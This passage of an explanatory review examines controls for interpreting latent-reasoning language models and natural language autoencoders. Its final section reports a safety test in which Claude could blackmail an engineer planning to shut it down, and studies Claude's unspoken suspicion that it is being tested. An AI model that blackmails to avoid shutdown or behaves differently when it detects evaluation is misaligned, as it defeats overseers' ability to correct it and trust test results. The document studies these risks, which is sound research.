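| ProsQA, CODI on Llama | 87.8 | 99.0 | 96.8 | 96.4 |
| Arithmetic, Coconut on GPT-2 | 16.8 | 33.1 | 22.4 | 22.1 |
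| Arithmetic, CODI on GPT-2 | 16.8 | 42.2 | 27.8 | 33.7 |
| Arithmetic, Coconut on Llama | 30.1 | 35.7 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Arithmetic, CODI on Llama | 30.1 | 56.0 | 36.1 | 33.7 |

On ProsQA, Coconut's 22-point lead on GPT-2 disappears because direct answers become almost as accurate as Coconut originally was. This is strong evidence that the lead came from the training data and curriculum.

The arithmetic rows show a similar pattern but are weaker evidence. The gap there closes mostly because the latent mode gets worse, by 22 points for CODI on Llama. Training one small model for three jobs seems to have hurt its performance in the latent mode, so the comparison can't show how much latent thoughts contribute when training focuses on them. Cywiński and colleagues ran the same kind of test for CODI on Llama and found a latent advantage of about five points, whereas Dilgren and Wiegreffe found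 a small disadvantage.

These near-ties don't contradict the early-stopping results on arithmetic. Coconut may depend on its thoughts to produce its answers, even if a model of the same size can learn to produce equally good answers without them.

### When several candidates do coexist

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, asked whether any latent reasoning model holds several candidates at once, known as superposition. They began with soft thinking, which needs no training and replaces the single token normally used as the next input with a weighted average of token embeddings, ẽ = Σ pₖeₖ, where pₖ is the probability of token k and eₖ is its embedding.

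In the reasoning model QwQ-32B, replacing a soft token's mixture with its most likely single token left the hidden states almost unchanged, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996. This is because the mixtures were already close to single tokens. Their average entropy was only 0.18 nats, about the same as a 96–4 split between two tokens (0.17 nats).

In one experiment, a smaller Qwen model received an equal mixture of random tokens, which ensured that the input held several candidates. The entropy of the logit-lens predictions collapsed in the final layers of the pretrained network but stayed high in a randomly initialized copy. This control shows that the collapse comes from training and not from the architecture.

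Coconut fine-tuned from GPT-2 didn't seem to use superposition either. It scored 99.0% on ProsQA with its six thoughts and 96.6% without them. Under the logit lens, the final answer dominated from the first position. A gradual narrowing appears instead when the model has to continue from the word "Every", so the apparent search depends partly on how one reads the thoughts.

Small models trained from scratch behaved differently from GPT-2. On a simplified ProsQA, a two-layer model scored 94.5% with latent thoughts and 13.8% without them, and its intermediate thoughts divided their probability between the correct next node and its wrong neighbors. The scores were 80.7% and 62.8% with eight layers, and 61.6% and 63.0% with twelve. A deep model can apparently learn to answer in one pass, which a two-layer model can't. The two-layer result is a useful positive control because it shows that the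 readout can detect competing candidates when they are present. But these models also had a different training procedure from GPT-2, so the lack of pretraining may not be the only reason for the contrast.

The fine-tuned model's shortcut also depends on how it was trained. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) changed Coconut's curriculum so that later stages reused data from earlier ones and early stages trained the model to predict only the next step, which meant the final answer appeared less often in training. Tests that added noise to the latent thoughts indicated that both changes were necessary to remove the shortcut on ProsQA. The negative results on fine-tuned Coconut therefore reflect its training recipe and don't establish what feedback can do.

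Another design adds depth instead of positions by running the same layers repeatedly at each token. Lu and colleagues (2025) studied such a model with versions of the logit lens and, according to Dilgren and Wiegreffe's summary, found evidence against both step-by-step reasoning and gradual refinement. The decoded tokens also became less meaningful as depth increased, so the lens may be a poor tool for that architecture.

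### Reconciling the two conclusions about arithmetic

Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that latent reasoning models largely carry out the expected solution and that researchers can usually read it. Aswal and colleagues conclude that readable patterns cannot establish how these models reason. The two groups used the same arithmetic data and the same two designs, and their measurements are mostly compatible, but they disagree about how strong a claim those measurements support.

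Both sets of evidence support the claim that one can decode intermediate results. Borrowed traces seldom match, and the plain GPT-2 almost never produces a hit. Finding the numbers in the pause control too doesn't weaken this claim, because they are still present in Coconut.

It also does not count against the claim that Coconut computed the 30. The pause control lacks feedback, but it has twelve trained layers and may have done the multiplication itself.

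The controls weaken the claim about feedback more than any other, and they weaken it more for ProsQA than for arithmetic. On ProsQA, the pause control shows the same narrowing as Coconut and comes within three points of its accuracy, and Coconut's accuracy hardly depends on its thoughts. These results leave little for a latent breadth-first search to explain. On arithmetic, Coconut is about nine points more accurate than the pause control in Aswal and colleagues' GPT-2 models and ten in Hao and colleagues' original ones. Feedback probably helps with arithmetic, but the evidence is this difference in accuracy, not the decoded numbers.

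Dilgren and Wiegreffe make their strongest claim when they suggest that the models use the decoded steps to reach their answers. The pause control shows that decoded numbers and answers can be only loosely connected. It has a hit at the first position in 65% of problems but answers only 26% correctly, so in at least 39% of all problems it has a correct intermediate result and a wrong answer. Interventions are needed to test whether an answer depends on a decoded number.

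Aswal and colleagues have released their pause models, so anyone could make the two studies easier to compare by running the search for complete gold traces on those models. If the search succeeded as often as it did on Coconut, complete traces would be no better than single numbers as evidence for feedback.

### Cost, matching and other routes

Shen and colleagues needed about 36 hours to train CODI on GPT-2 using one A100, a data-center graphics processor. At that rate, it is practical to train one control but not enough of them for a null distribution. If each trained control counts as one draw from a null model, one control can't give a p-value below 1/2, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19. Training 19 would take about four weeks on the same processor, even though GPT-2 is one of the smallest language models in use. Aswal and colleagues' confidence intervals come from resampling test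 problems, so they don't include variation between training runs.

If one control model trained without the claimed mechanism shows the pattern, that is enough to establish that the pattern doesn't require the mechanism. But if a single control lacks the pattern, the mechanism may be responsible, or that training run may have gone differently by chance.

Matching a control to the model it tests is also difficult. The pause control closely matches Coconut, but it differs from CODI in its curriculum, its loss and how training updates its weights, and it has no feedback. A fair control for CODI would keep the distillation from written solutions and replace only the fed-back thoughts with learned vectors. All the latent reasoning models here are small and use six thoughts each, and larger models may rely on feedback more or less.

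Removing a mechanism also changes what a model learns. The pause control might spread across its layers a calculation that Coconut spreads across its thoughts, and the two could show the same numbers for different reasons. Longer problems can separate these cases, because the pause control has a fixed number of layers, while feedback adds another pass with each thought. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) compared direct, written-step and pause-token models with two based on Coconut, on problems that required more steps than any in training. The models with feedback did best, although their training included no intermediate steps, and good performance within the training range did not predict success beyond it. Carmen's puzzle, with two independent products and a sum, is too shallow to force such a difference. A chain of a dozen calculations, each using the previous result, would better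 test whether feedback allows calculations that a fixed stack of layers cannot perform.

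## Controls for interventions on latent states

To test whether the answer 70 depends on the 30 in Carmen's second latent thought, a researcher changes the thought while the model is running and checks whether the answer changes. A change is weak evidence on its own, because any large enough disturbance can change the answer, whatever the thought contained.

### What a large disturbance can do

*How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* added random noise to the latent state just before each model answered. The noise had a standard deviation of 100 in every dimension, which gives it a length of about 2,800 on GPT-2, compared with an average of 24 for the latent states.

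The study compared four designs. Coconut and CODI are weakly supervised, because their training doesn't specify what each thought should contain. SIM-CoT adds a loss that trains each thought so that a decoder can recover the matching written step from it. CoLaR trains thoughts to match averaged representations of several written tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the noise.

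| Method | Supervision | GSM8k, GPT-2 | GSM8k, Llama | ProsQA, GPT-2 | ProsQA, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | Weak | 34.1 → 3.8 | 37.0 → 20.6 | 97.8 → 89.0 | 99.4 → 99.4 |
| CODI | Weak | 43.6 → 8.9 | 55.6 → 27.5 | 80.8 → 80.8 | 100 → 99.6 |
| SIM-CoT | Strong | 42.2 → 7.1 | 56.0 → 10.1 | 80.6 → 75.6 | 100 → 97.6 |
| CoLaR | Strong | 18.4 → 2.8 | 25.2 → 3.3 | 77.5 → 46.8 | 98.2 → 60.9 |
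| Written steps | Text | 43.6 → 0.1 | 61.7 → 0.0 | 81.0 → 0.0 | 90.6 → 0.4 |

Most of the latent models stay accurate on ProsQA under this much noise, so they evidently don't need the state that the noise destroyed. A collapse in accuracy is much harder to interpret. Each ProsQA question has two possible answers, so a model that had lost only its reasoning should still be right about half the time. The accuracy of the models that write their steps fell to almost zero, so the noise must have damaged their ability to give any sensible answer.

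The study concludes that weak supervision encourages shortcuts. On Llama, Coconut and CODI kept about half of their arithmetic accuracy, while SIM-CoT kept 18% and CoLaR 13%. The same contrast doesn't appear on GPT-2, where Coconut kept 11% of its accuracy and CoLaR 15%.

### Four replacements for the 30

Smaller and better-chosen replacements make clearer predictions. Suppose Carmen's answer really depends on the 30 at Latent 1.

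| Replacement | What it controls for | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector of the same length | The size of the input | Often wrong, and 85 only by luck |
| Change in a random direction or subspace | The number of dimensions changed | 70 |
| Thought from another problem with a 30 | Disruption from the patch itself | 70 |
| Thought from another problem with a 45 | Everything except the value | 85 |

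The first control is a Gaussian vector z rescaled to the length of the thought h, giving ‖h‖z/‖z‖. If this vector does as much damage as the real intervention, the damage may have nothing to do with the number 30.

When a researcher claims that a few particular directions carry a number, the control should use a random subspace with as many dimensions and make a change of the same length. Matching only the dimensions isn't enough, because a random subspace of k dimensions contains on average only k/D of the squared length of a vector with D dimensions. For ten dimensions in GPT-2 that is 1.3%, so removing them may do nothing simply because they contained so little of the vector.

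The third and fourth controls are patches from other problems, and the donor's final answer should differ from the answer expected if the patch transfers only the intermediate value. If the researcher only changes Carmen's crosswords to 15 minutes each, the donor's own answer is 85. A patch that carried over the finished answer would then produce the same result as one that carried over the 45. A better donor computes 9 × 5 = 45 and then 45 + 10 = 55. An answer of 85 would mean that the model added the new 45 to Carmen's 40, while 55 would mean that it copied the donor's answer. For the same reason, the donor with a 30 should have a final answer other than 70.

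A specific prediction also allows a permutation test. Donors holding 45, 60 and 24 should lead to outputs of 85, 100 and 64. The researcher can shuffle these predictions among the donors and count how often they still match the model's outputs. If disturbed models tend to output round numbers, the shuffled predictions will match about as often as the real ones.

The patch may fail even if the model uses the 30. It replaces the vector that goes back into the model but doesn't change the position that produced it, so later positions can still attend to the 30 there. The question also still contains 10 and 3, from which the model could recompute 30. An answer of 70 after the fourth patch therefore doesn't rule out that the model depends on the 30. The same controls apply if a researcher edits a verbalizer's description and turns it back into an activation.

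### Patching CODI

In December 2025, Cywiński and colleagues ran several of these controls on a CODI model built on Llama-3.2-1B, using 20 problem templates with small numbers. In one template, a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5, and then each member recruits 2 more. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. Using the logit lens, they found the first intermediate result in the third latent vector and the second in the fifth.

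Replacing one vector at a time with an average taken over other prompts left accuracy unchanged when those prompts had the same intermediate values, so the patching itself did not lower accuracy. When the prompts had different intermediate values, accuracy fell, but only for replacements of the third and fifth vectors, where the lens had found those values.

They then put a different second result into the fifth vector. The model gave the predicted new answer much more often than with a random vector, including when the average came from other templates. It still often gave its old answer, perhaps because the question still pointed to it.

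A further experiment removed most of this help from the question by averaging the question's activations over 50 versions of each template, which blurred the numbers but kept the structure. Accuracy fell from 55% to almost zero. Putting the original latent vectors back raised it to about 20%. Vectors from other prompts raised it just as much if they had the same intermediate values, but not at all if the values differed.

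This is good evidence that the model uses the decoded numbers, because each patch had a different predicted effect and the results matched the predictions. The main limitation is that every problem had the same simple structure, with two intermediate results in known places.

### When zeroing hurts and noise does not

Researchers often set a latent thought to zero to remove its content, but a zero vector is an unusual input that the model may never have received in training. In a layer without bias terms, it produces a zero query, so attention gives equal weight to every unmasked position.

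Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence*, built Switch, a version of Qwen3-8B that writes ordinary reasoning but can enter a latent mode partway through. They tested it on competition mathematics and looked closely at problems it answered correctly after using the latent mode. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, ran similar tests on a 14-billion-parameter chess model with four latent thoughts, and counted how often its moves were legal.

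| Replacement for the thoughts | Switch, correct answers (%) | Chess, legal moves (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 58 |
| Random vectors of the same length | 90.5 | 60 |
| Thoughts left out | 81.0 | 57 |
| Zero vectors | 33.3 | 9 |

The order is nearly the same, but the conclusions are opposite. Yang and colleagues conclude that the latent step performs computation that matters to the answer. Kshirsagar concludes that the chess model doesn't rely on what its thoughts contain.

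The random vectors are a better test of content than the zeros, and the results favor Kshirsagar's reading. The random vectors contain no information about the problem, yet Switch still answered about nine in ten problems correctly. The collapse after zeroing mostly shows that Switch can't handle zeros.

The remaining loss of 9.5 points could reflect useful content, but it's weak evidence. All the Switch percentages fit a set of just 21 problems, in which case Switch got two fewer problems right with random vectors and four fewer without the thoughts. The set also contained only problems that Switch normally gets right, so a disturbance could lower the score but not raise it. On the unselected problems, Switch scored 72% with random vectors, about the same as this version's normal 72.6%.

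Another control in the chess experiment replaced every thought with one average thought, taken from 30 other boards, which left legality at 58%. An average removes content more gently than a zero vector because it looks more like a normal thought. Kshirsagar also replaced the thoughts with padding tokens to check whether leaving them out had hurt the model only by shortening the sequence. Legality fell to 53%, lower than when the thoughts were missing, but the model had never learned to attend to padding, so this control introduced a new confound.

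The chess model is poorly suited to studying latent reasoning, though. Its moves matched the first choice of the chess engine Stockfish only 9–10% of the time, which Kshirsagar says is roughly the rate for random legal moves. Its thoughts were also almost identical across boards, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. They had little content for the model to use, so the result doesn't apply to arithmetic, where the thoughts differ between problems.

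Swapping whole sets of thoughts between questions avoids unnatural inputs. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) cites earlier work in which such swaps had little effect on Coconut's accuracy. If the model used its thoughts, the swaps should have made most of its answers wrong.

### Changing the question

Dilgren and Wiegreffe developed a test that leaves the activations alone. Their method, forward chaining, doesn't need a known solution:

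1. Take the highest-ranked whole number at each latent position as the result of a step.
2. List the calculations that could have produced it from numbers in the question, the previous position or earlier results.
3. Write three new versions of the question, each changing one number that the proposed calculation uses.
4. Check whether the decoded result changes to the value that the calculation predicts.
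5. Work back from the final answer and join the verified steps into a trace.

The new questions are necessary because Carmen's 40 could come from either 5 × 8 or 30 + 10. If Carmen solves 9 sudokus instead of 8, the first calculation gives 45 and the second still gives 40.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the method to 460 problems in which each number was different and fit in a single token. For Coconut on GPT-2, they verified a complete trace for 93% of correct answers when one of the three checks per step had to succeed, 84% when two had to succeed, and 67% when all three did. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers. Coconut's rate was also up to 49 points lower on Llama than on GPT-2.

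The 67% is the most convincing of these figures. If a wrong calculation has an independent 10% chance of passing each of three checks, it will pass at least one 27% of the time, but all three only 0.1% of the time. The search may also try several calculations, which would make a false pass more likely under either rule. But requiring all three rejects correct traces when the model makes an arithmetic error on a new question or solves it in a different way.

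Forward chaining is strong evidence that the 40 comes from multiplying 5 by 8, since the logit lens can't multiply, but it doesn't show that the answer uses the 40. If the model calculated the 40 as a by-product and reached 70 by another route, both numbers would still change correctly with the question. The short program that sees only the question would also pass every check. Only a patch that changes the thought while keeping the question fixed can show whether the answer uses the 40.

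### Removing, restoring and rescaling thoughts

Aswal and colleagues intervened on their GPT-2 models in three ways. The simplest was to remove all the thoughts before the model answered. The table gives accuracy with and without the thoughts.

| Model | ProsQA (%) | Arithmetic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pause control | 95.4 → 95.6 | 26.4 → 21.4 |
| Coconut | 98.0 → 97.8 | 35.7 → 7.7 |
| Mixed-stage Coconut | 96.0 → 91.8 | 30.8 → 39.1 |
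| CODI | 80.0 → 80.0 | 41.8 → 25.6 |

On ProsQA, the thoughts again make almost no difference. On arithmetic, Coconut loses 28 points and the pause control loses only 5. Some of Coconut's loss may come from answering in an unfamiliar format, but the size of the gap suggests its thoughts do something the pause positions don't.

Mixed-stage Coconut's accuracy rises by 8 points, to 39.1%, when its latent thoughts are removed, perhaps because its mixed training lets it go back to writing out the steps. The GPT-2 trained to write out its steps has a similar accuracy of 41.9%. A removal experiment should therefore record what the model writes as well as whether its answer is correct.

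The second intervention, causal tracing, restores activations. Aswal and colleagues ran the model on a partner problem with a different answer and inserted activations from the original problem. They measured how much of the original output returned:

effect = 1 − D(patched)/D(partner),

where D is the average KL divergence, a measure of how far the next-token probabilities are from those of the original run. An effect of 1 means that the patch restored the output completely, and 0 means that it did nothing.

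On ProsQA, restoring the question's activations had a strong effect, but restoring the thoughts had none. In arithmetic, restoring all the thoughts worked best for Coconut, mixed-stage Coconut and CODI, even though the rest of the run came from the partner problem. Restoring a single thought had only a small effect. The arithmetic thoughts therefore carry enough information to determine much of the answer. But restoring all of Carmen's thoughts would bring back the 30, the 40 and perhaps the 70 together, so it wouldn't show that the model added 30 and 40.

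In the third intervention, Aswal and colleagues looked for the directions that matter within each thought. They calculated the gradient of the loss with respect to the thought for many problems and kept the main directions of these gradients, enough to account for 95% of their squared size. They then multiplied the part of the thought in those directions by a factor α, using 0 to remove it and values as high as 100 to amplify it. For comparison, they did the same with a random subspace of equal dimension.

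In arithmetic, removing the gradient directions lowered accuracy in every model, while removing the random ones had no effect. Some of this difference may arise because a random subspace usually contains less of the thought, so removing it changes the thought less. Amplifying the gradient directions changed answers about as often as amplifying the random ones, so a large enough change in almost any direction evidently can alter the answer.

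On ProsQA, removing the gradient directions had no effect, but amplifying them changed more answers than amplifying random directions in both Coconut and the pause control. Aswal and colleagues conclude that models use their thoughts to varying degrees, rather than either using or bypassing them. The ProsQA result supports this less strongly than the arithmetic result. Aswal and colleagues chose these directions because the loss is sensitive to them, and a thought that can change an answer when amplified many times may have no influence at its normal strength.

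### Spare routes

Removing a thought can also make it look unused when the model uses it. Carmen's 30 ranks first at Latent 1 and second at Latent 5, and the model still has access to the 10 and the 3. If either copy of the 30 is enough to get the answer, removing only one leaves the answer at 70. Testing the two positions separately would then suggest that the model uses neither. Aswal and colleagues make the same point about removing all the thoughts, because a model may switch to another circuit that solves the problem without them.

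*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* set one thought at a time to zero and measured the effect on what later thoughts predicted. With written reasoning, a step mostly influenced the next step. In the latent models, the influence often skipped steps, and in Coconut it frequently went from an early thought straight to the last one. This is a reason to expect that a latent model can work around a damaged thought, since later thoughts may be able to draw directly on several earlier ones.

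In the same study, zeroing a single latent thought changed about 10–20% of answers, or more, for several models on GSM8k. It usually changed fewer than 10% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions. These rates could understate how much the models use the thought, because a model may still reach the same answer through other computations. They could also overstate it, because a zero vector may disrupt the model by being unlike its normal latent states.

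Removing several thoughts at once can expose a spare route, but seven positions have 21 pairs and 127 possible combinations. A patch with a different value is often more sensitive. If Latent 1 now holds 45 and Latent 5 still holds 30, the model may continue to answer 70, but 85 should become more likely. The researcher can measure

ln p(85) − ln p(70)

before and after the patch, and compare the change with the changes caused by same-value patches. This can detect an influence too weak to change the written answer.

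### Maps that do the work themselves

Patching a whole latent thought replaces everything in it. To change only one value, such as an intermediate result of 30, researchers often learn a map that separates the hidden state into parts, and claim that one part corresponds to a variable in an algorithm. They swap that part between two runs, apply the inverse map and let the model continue. Interchange-intervention accuracy is how often the model's output matches the algorithm's output after the same swap.

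*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that this test becomes meaningless if the map can be any reversible function, because under fairly mild assumptions, for any network and any algorithm for the task, some reversible map makes the network appear to implement the algorithm. The assumptions include that different inputs produce different hidden states and that each possible output results from some hidden state.

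Carmen's problem shows roughly how such a map can make an intervention succeed even if the network never calculated a product. The map identifies the question from the hidden state, multiplies 10 by 3 itself and stores the result in a part labeled "first product". When the researcher replaces this 30 with 45, the inverse map returns a hidden state that makes the network output 85.

Sutter and colleagues showed this in practice by using flexible maps on randomly initialized networks. They reached more than 80% intervention accuracy on a task about whether pairs of objects match. With random language models, they reached 100% on indirect object identification, which means completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The smallest trained Pythia models also fitted the algorithm, although they couldn't do the task. The partly random autoencoders that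 matched trained ones at causal editing are a milder example, since they scored well without a fully learned readout.

Sutter and colleagues say the problem doesn't arise if the map must be linear, but a linear map may miss information that a network stores nonlinearly. As with probes, a researcher can fit equally flexible maps to the trained network and to random ones, and report how the scores change as the maps become more complex. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps became sufficient as training progressed, so the complexity required can indicate learning even when the best score is always 100%.

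### The subspace illusion

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that linear interventions can also mislead because a patch may produce the expected change in output by activating a dormant pathway that the model wasn't using.

Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first reflects the value of interest, but later layers don't use it. The second affects the output but is zero on every normal input. The original run has the state (−1, 0) and the donor run has (1, 0).

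Patching the first coordinate doesn't change the output, because later layers don't use it. Patching the second doesn't either, because it's zero in both runs. But patching along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2 does change the output. The original state has a component of −1/√2 along v and the donor has 1/√2, so the patch adds (1, 1) to the original state and gives (0, 1), where the second coordinate is now 1.

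A random direction in a large hidden state would rarely have this effect, so the researcher's direction would easily beat that control. But a search for the direction that changes the output most may find such a direction every time. Patching the whole state is a better check. It gives (1, 0), which leaves the output unchanged, and patching part of the state shouldn't change the output if patching all of it doesn't. The researcher can also check whether the patched state resembles any that the model produces on its own.

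In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. This is a serious problem for the definition, because almost any direction can be split into a part that later layers use and a part that they don't. Wu and colleagues also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions.

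The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Makelov and colleagues argue that a successful subspace patch needs further evidence, but they don't reject the method. Wu and colleagues accept that the examples were useful to the field. A claim about Carmen's 30 should therefore not depend on a single learned direction, especially if patching the whole thought doesn't produce the same new answer.

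### Testing circuits against random circuits

An explanation may also name a whole circuit, a small set of a model's components and connections that supposedly performs a task. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed three strict tests:

- In the equivalence test, the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other about half the time.
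- In the independence test, the researcher disables the circuit, and the performance of what remains should then be unrelated to that of the full model.
- In the minimality test, every connection should matter. The researcher adds random paths to the circuit to find out how much the removal of a useless connection changes the score.

They tested two circuits that programmers had built into models by hand and four that researchers had found in trained transformers.

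| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hand-built circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (completing code documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (a war that began in 1973 ends later) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The null hypothesis in these tests is that the circuit has the ideal property, so a circuit passes unless there is enough evidence against that hypothesis. Almost any circuit could pass a test with very few examples, so failing is more informative than passing.

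Shi and colleagues also describe a sufficiency test, which a circuit passes only if it reproduces the model's behavior better than a set share of random circuits, such as 90%. The four discovered circuits failed some of the strict tests but were far from random. The difficulty of the sufficiency test depends on how the random circuits are chosen. It is easy to pass if most of them don't connect the relevant words to the answer.

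For Carmen's puzzle, the proposed circuit might run from the question through Latents 1 and 4 to the answer. A fair random circuit would have the same number of connections and run from the question through two latents to the answer. The independence test would disable the proposed circuit on many similar problems. If the model still usually solved the problems it solves when intact, it would have another route to the answer.

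## Decoded thoughts with no known answer

Carmen's 30 is easy to check because her puzzle has a known answer. Researchers would also like to read thoughts that have no known answer to check against, such as a model's suspicion that someone is testing it.

In one safety test, Anthropic checked whether Claude Opus 4.6 would blackmail an engineer named Kyle after learning that he planned to shut it down and was having an affair. In one run, Claude decided against blackmail and wrote nothing to suggest that it doubted the scenario, but a readout of its activations produced the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If Claude really suspected a test, its restraint is weaker evidence of how it would behave in a real company.

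The readout was a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which pairs a verbalizer with a second model that turns descriptions back into activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trained NLAs for three Claude models and used them in Anthropic's pre-release audits.

### How the two halves work

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target model.

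1. The researchers take a hidden state h from one token, usually about two-thirds of the way through the target's layers, and scale it to length 1.
2. The verbalizer receives h in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes an explanation z of a few hundred tokens. It never sees the text that the target was reading.
3. The reconstructor reads z and produces an estimate of the activation, AR(z).
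4. Regression training moves the reconstructor's estimates closer to h. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for explanations that lead to close estimates.

The loss and the usual score, the fraction of variance explained (FVE), are

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

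Untrained copies write nonsense, so both halves first went through a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote summaries of text snippets, and the two halves learned to convert activations into these summaries and back. This gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4, which reinforcement learning raised to 0.6–0.8.

The warm start also affects how the explanations sound. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prompted Opus to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each snippet, and they admit that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness". The verbalizer therefore learned to write about a model's thoughts from summaries Opus wrote after seeing only the text.

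### Why good reconstruction allows false sentences

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests whether an explanation contains enough information to identify an activation. An explanation can pass this test while describing the activation wrongly, just as "the man drinking champagne" can pick out the right guest at a party even if his glass holds sparkling water. Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, found that explanations picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that linear probes classified the same activations better.

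The score is also insensitive to small parts of an activation. Suppose that suspecting a test moves the activation by +a along some direction, not suspecting one moves it by −a, and the two are equally common. Suppose also that this direction holds 0.1% of the total variance. An explanation that always gets the suspicion backwards makes an error of 2a. Its squared error is 4a², or 0.4% of the total variance, so FVE falls by only 0.004. An NLA with an FVE of 0.7 could be wrong about every suspicion without anyone noticing from the score.

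A reconstructor can get much of the score from the text alone. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that received only the last twelve tokens of the original text. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA that read activations from twelve positions. An NLA can raise its score by quoting its input, and the twelve-position NLA repeated 11 consecutive input tokens on average.

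Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the two halves communicate in a private code. Paraphrasing the explanations, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly. The information therefore seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words, but these tests don't show whether the explanations are true.

### Training past the warm start

A verbalizer stopped at the warm start is a useful baseline because it has the same style and much of the same knowledge as the finished one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the two on five tasks with known answers, such as classifying the input or reporting whether a mark in a quiz pointed to correct or incorrect options. Scores improved during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. For example, the Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83% to 86% on classification.

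These gains are evidence that reinforcement learning makes the explanations more informative, but not that an NLA reveals anything that isn't already in the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five tasks.

Better reconstruction also doesn't guarantee better explanations. In Bazzani and Mossing's twelve training runs, every evaluation improved during the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations got worse at naming plausible methods for solving math problems and at identifying when a passage was written.

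### Invented details

Researchers still have the text that the target model read, so they can check an explanation's claims about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract and judge such claims. For a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA correctly identified the subject but also named a chronicle, "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the passage didn't mention. Claims about themes were more often right than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were related to the text.

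The researchers also deleted claims one at a time and reconstructed the activation after each deletion. On average, removing a true claim hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims in a particular explanation were false. Claims that recurred across the last ten tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers look for repeated themes and distrust isolated details.

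This advice is sensible, but a wrong guess can also recur, because neighboring tokens are not independent observations and the same verbalizer reads all of them. The evidence covers only claims about the text, and a verbalizer might be more or less accurate about what Claude suspects than about Korean history.

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training on Claude, but Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that it grows in open models, and they trace part of the problem to the reward. Suppose an activation encodes a number. "Either 20 or 40" and "about 30, give or take 10" describe different possibilities, but the best single guess for both is 30, with an average squared error of 100, so the usual reward cannot distinguish them. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of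 activations that fit an explanation, which slowed the growth in false claims.

Bazzani and Mossing instead added a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones. Doing this throughout training made the explanations vague, so they did it only in the last 50 steps, which made claims about the text substantially more accurate. The judge ignored claims about the model's inner state because it couldn't check them. After such training, a low error rate on claims about the text is weaker evidence that the other claims are accurate.

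### Measuring an unwritten suspicion

To measure how often Claude suspects it is being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from its responses in each transcript and had a grader read the NLA's explanation of each. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 explanations referred to an evaluation. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

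If each of a transcript's 50 explanations had an independent 0.6% chance of a false alarm, the rule would flag 1 − 0.994⁵⁰, or 26%, of transcripts with no suspicion in them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, reports the same rate for SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems. A constant rate of false alarms can't explain that result, because the same rule flagged less than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai and two of 50 internal coding transcripts, both of which were about designing evaluations.

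The rate exceeded 5% on ten of sixteen evaluations, and on seven of those ten Claude never wrote that it suspected anything. The rate was 16% in a test of destructive actions during coding.

The contrast with real traffic could have a simpler explanation: test prompts have a recognizable format. One of the verbalizer's explanations that the grader counted as aware contained the phrase "Consistent with swebench task format". Claude may recognize a format without suspecting that anyone is testing it. The verbalizer is also a copy of Claude, so it may itself recognize the benchmark from whatever information about the text the activation preserves.

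Fraser-Taliente and colleagues next had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just analyzed a compound in the lab. Measured awareness was equal or lower on all eleven, though several differences were within the noise. Since the task stayed the same, its subject can't explain the drop. But the rewriting also removed visible signs of a test, and a separate Claude grader that compared the prompts often judged the new ones more realistic. A verbalizer that only recovered the prompt's text would therefore also show lower awareness.

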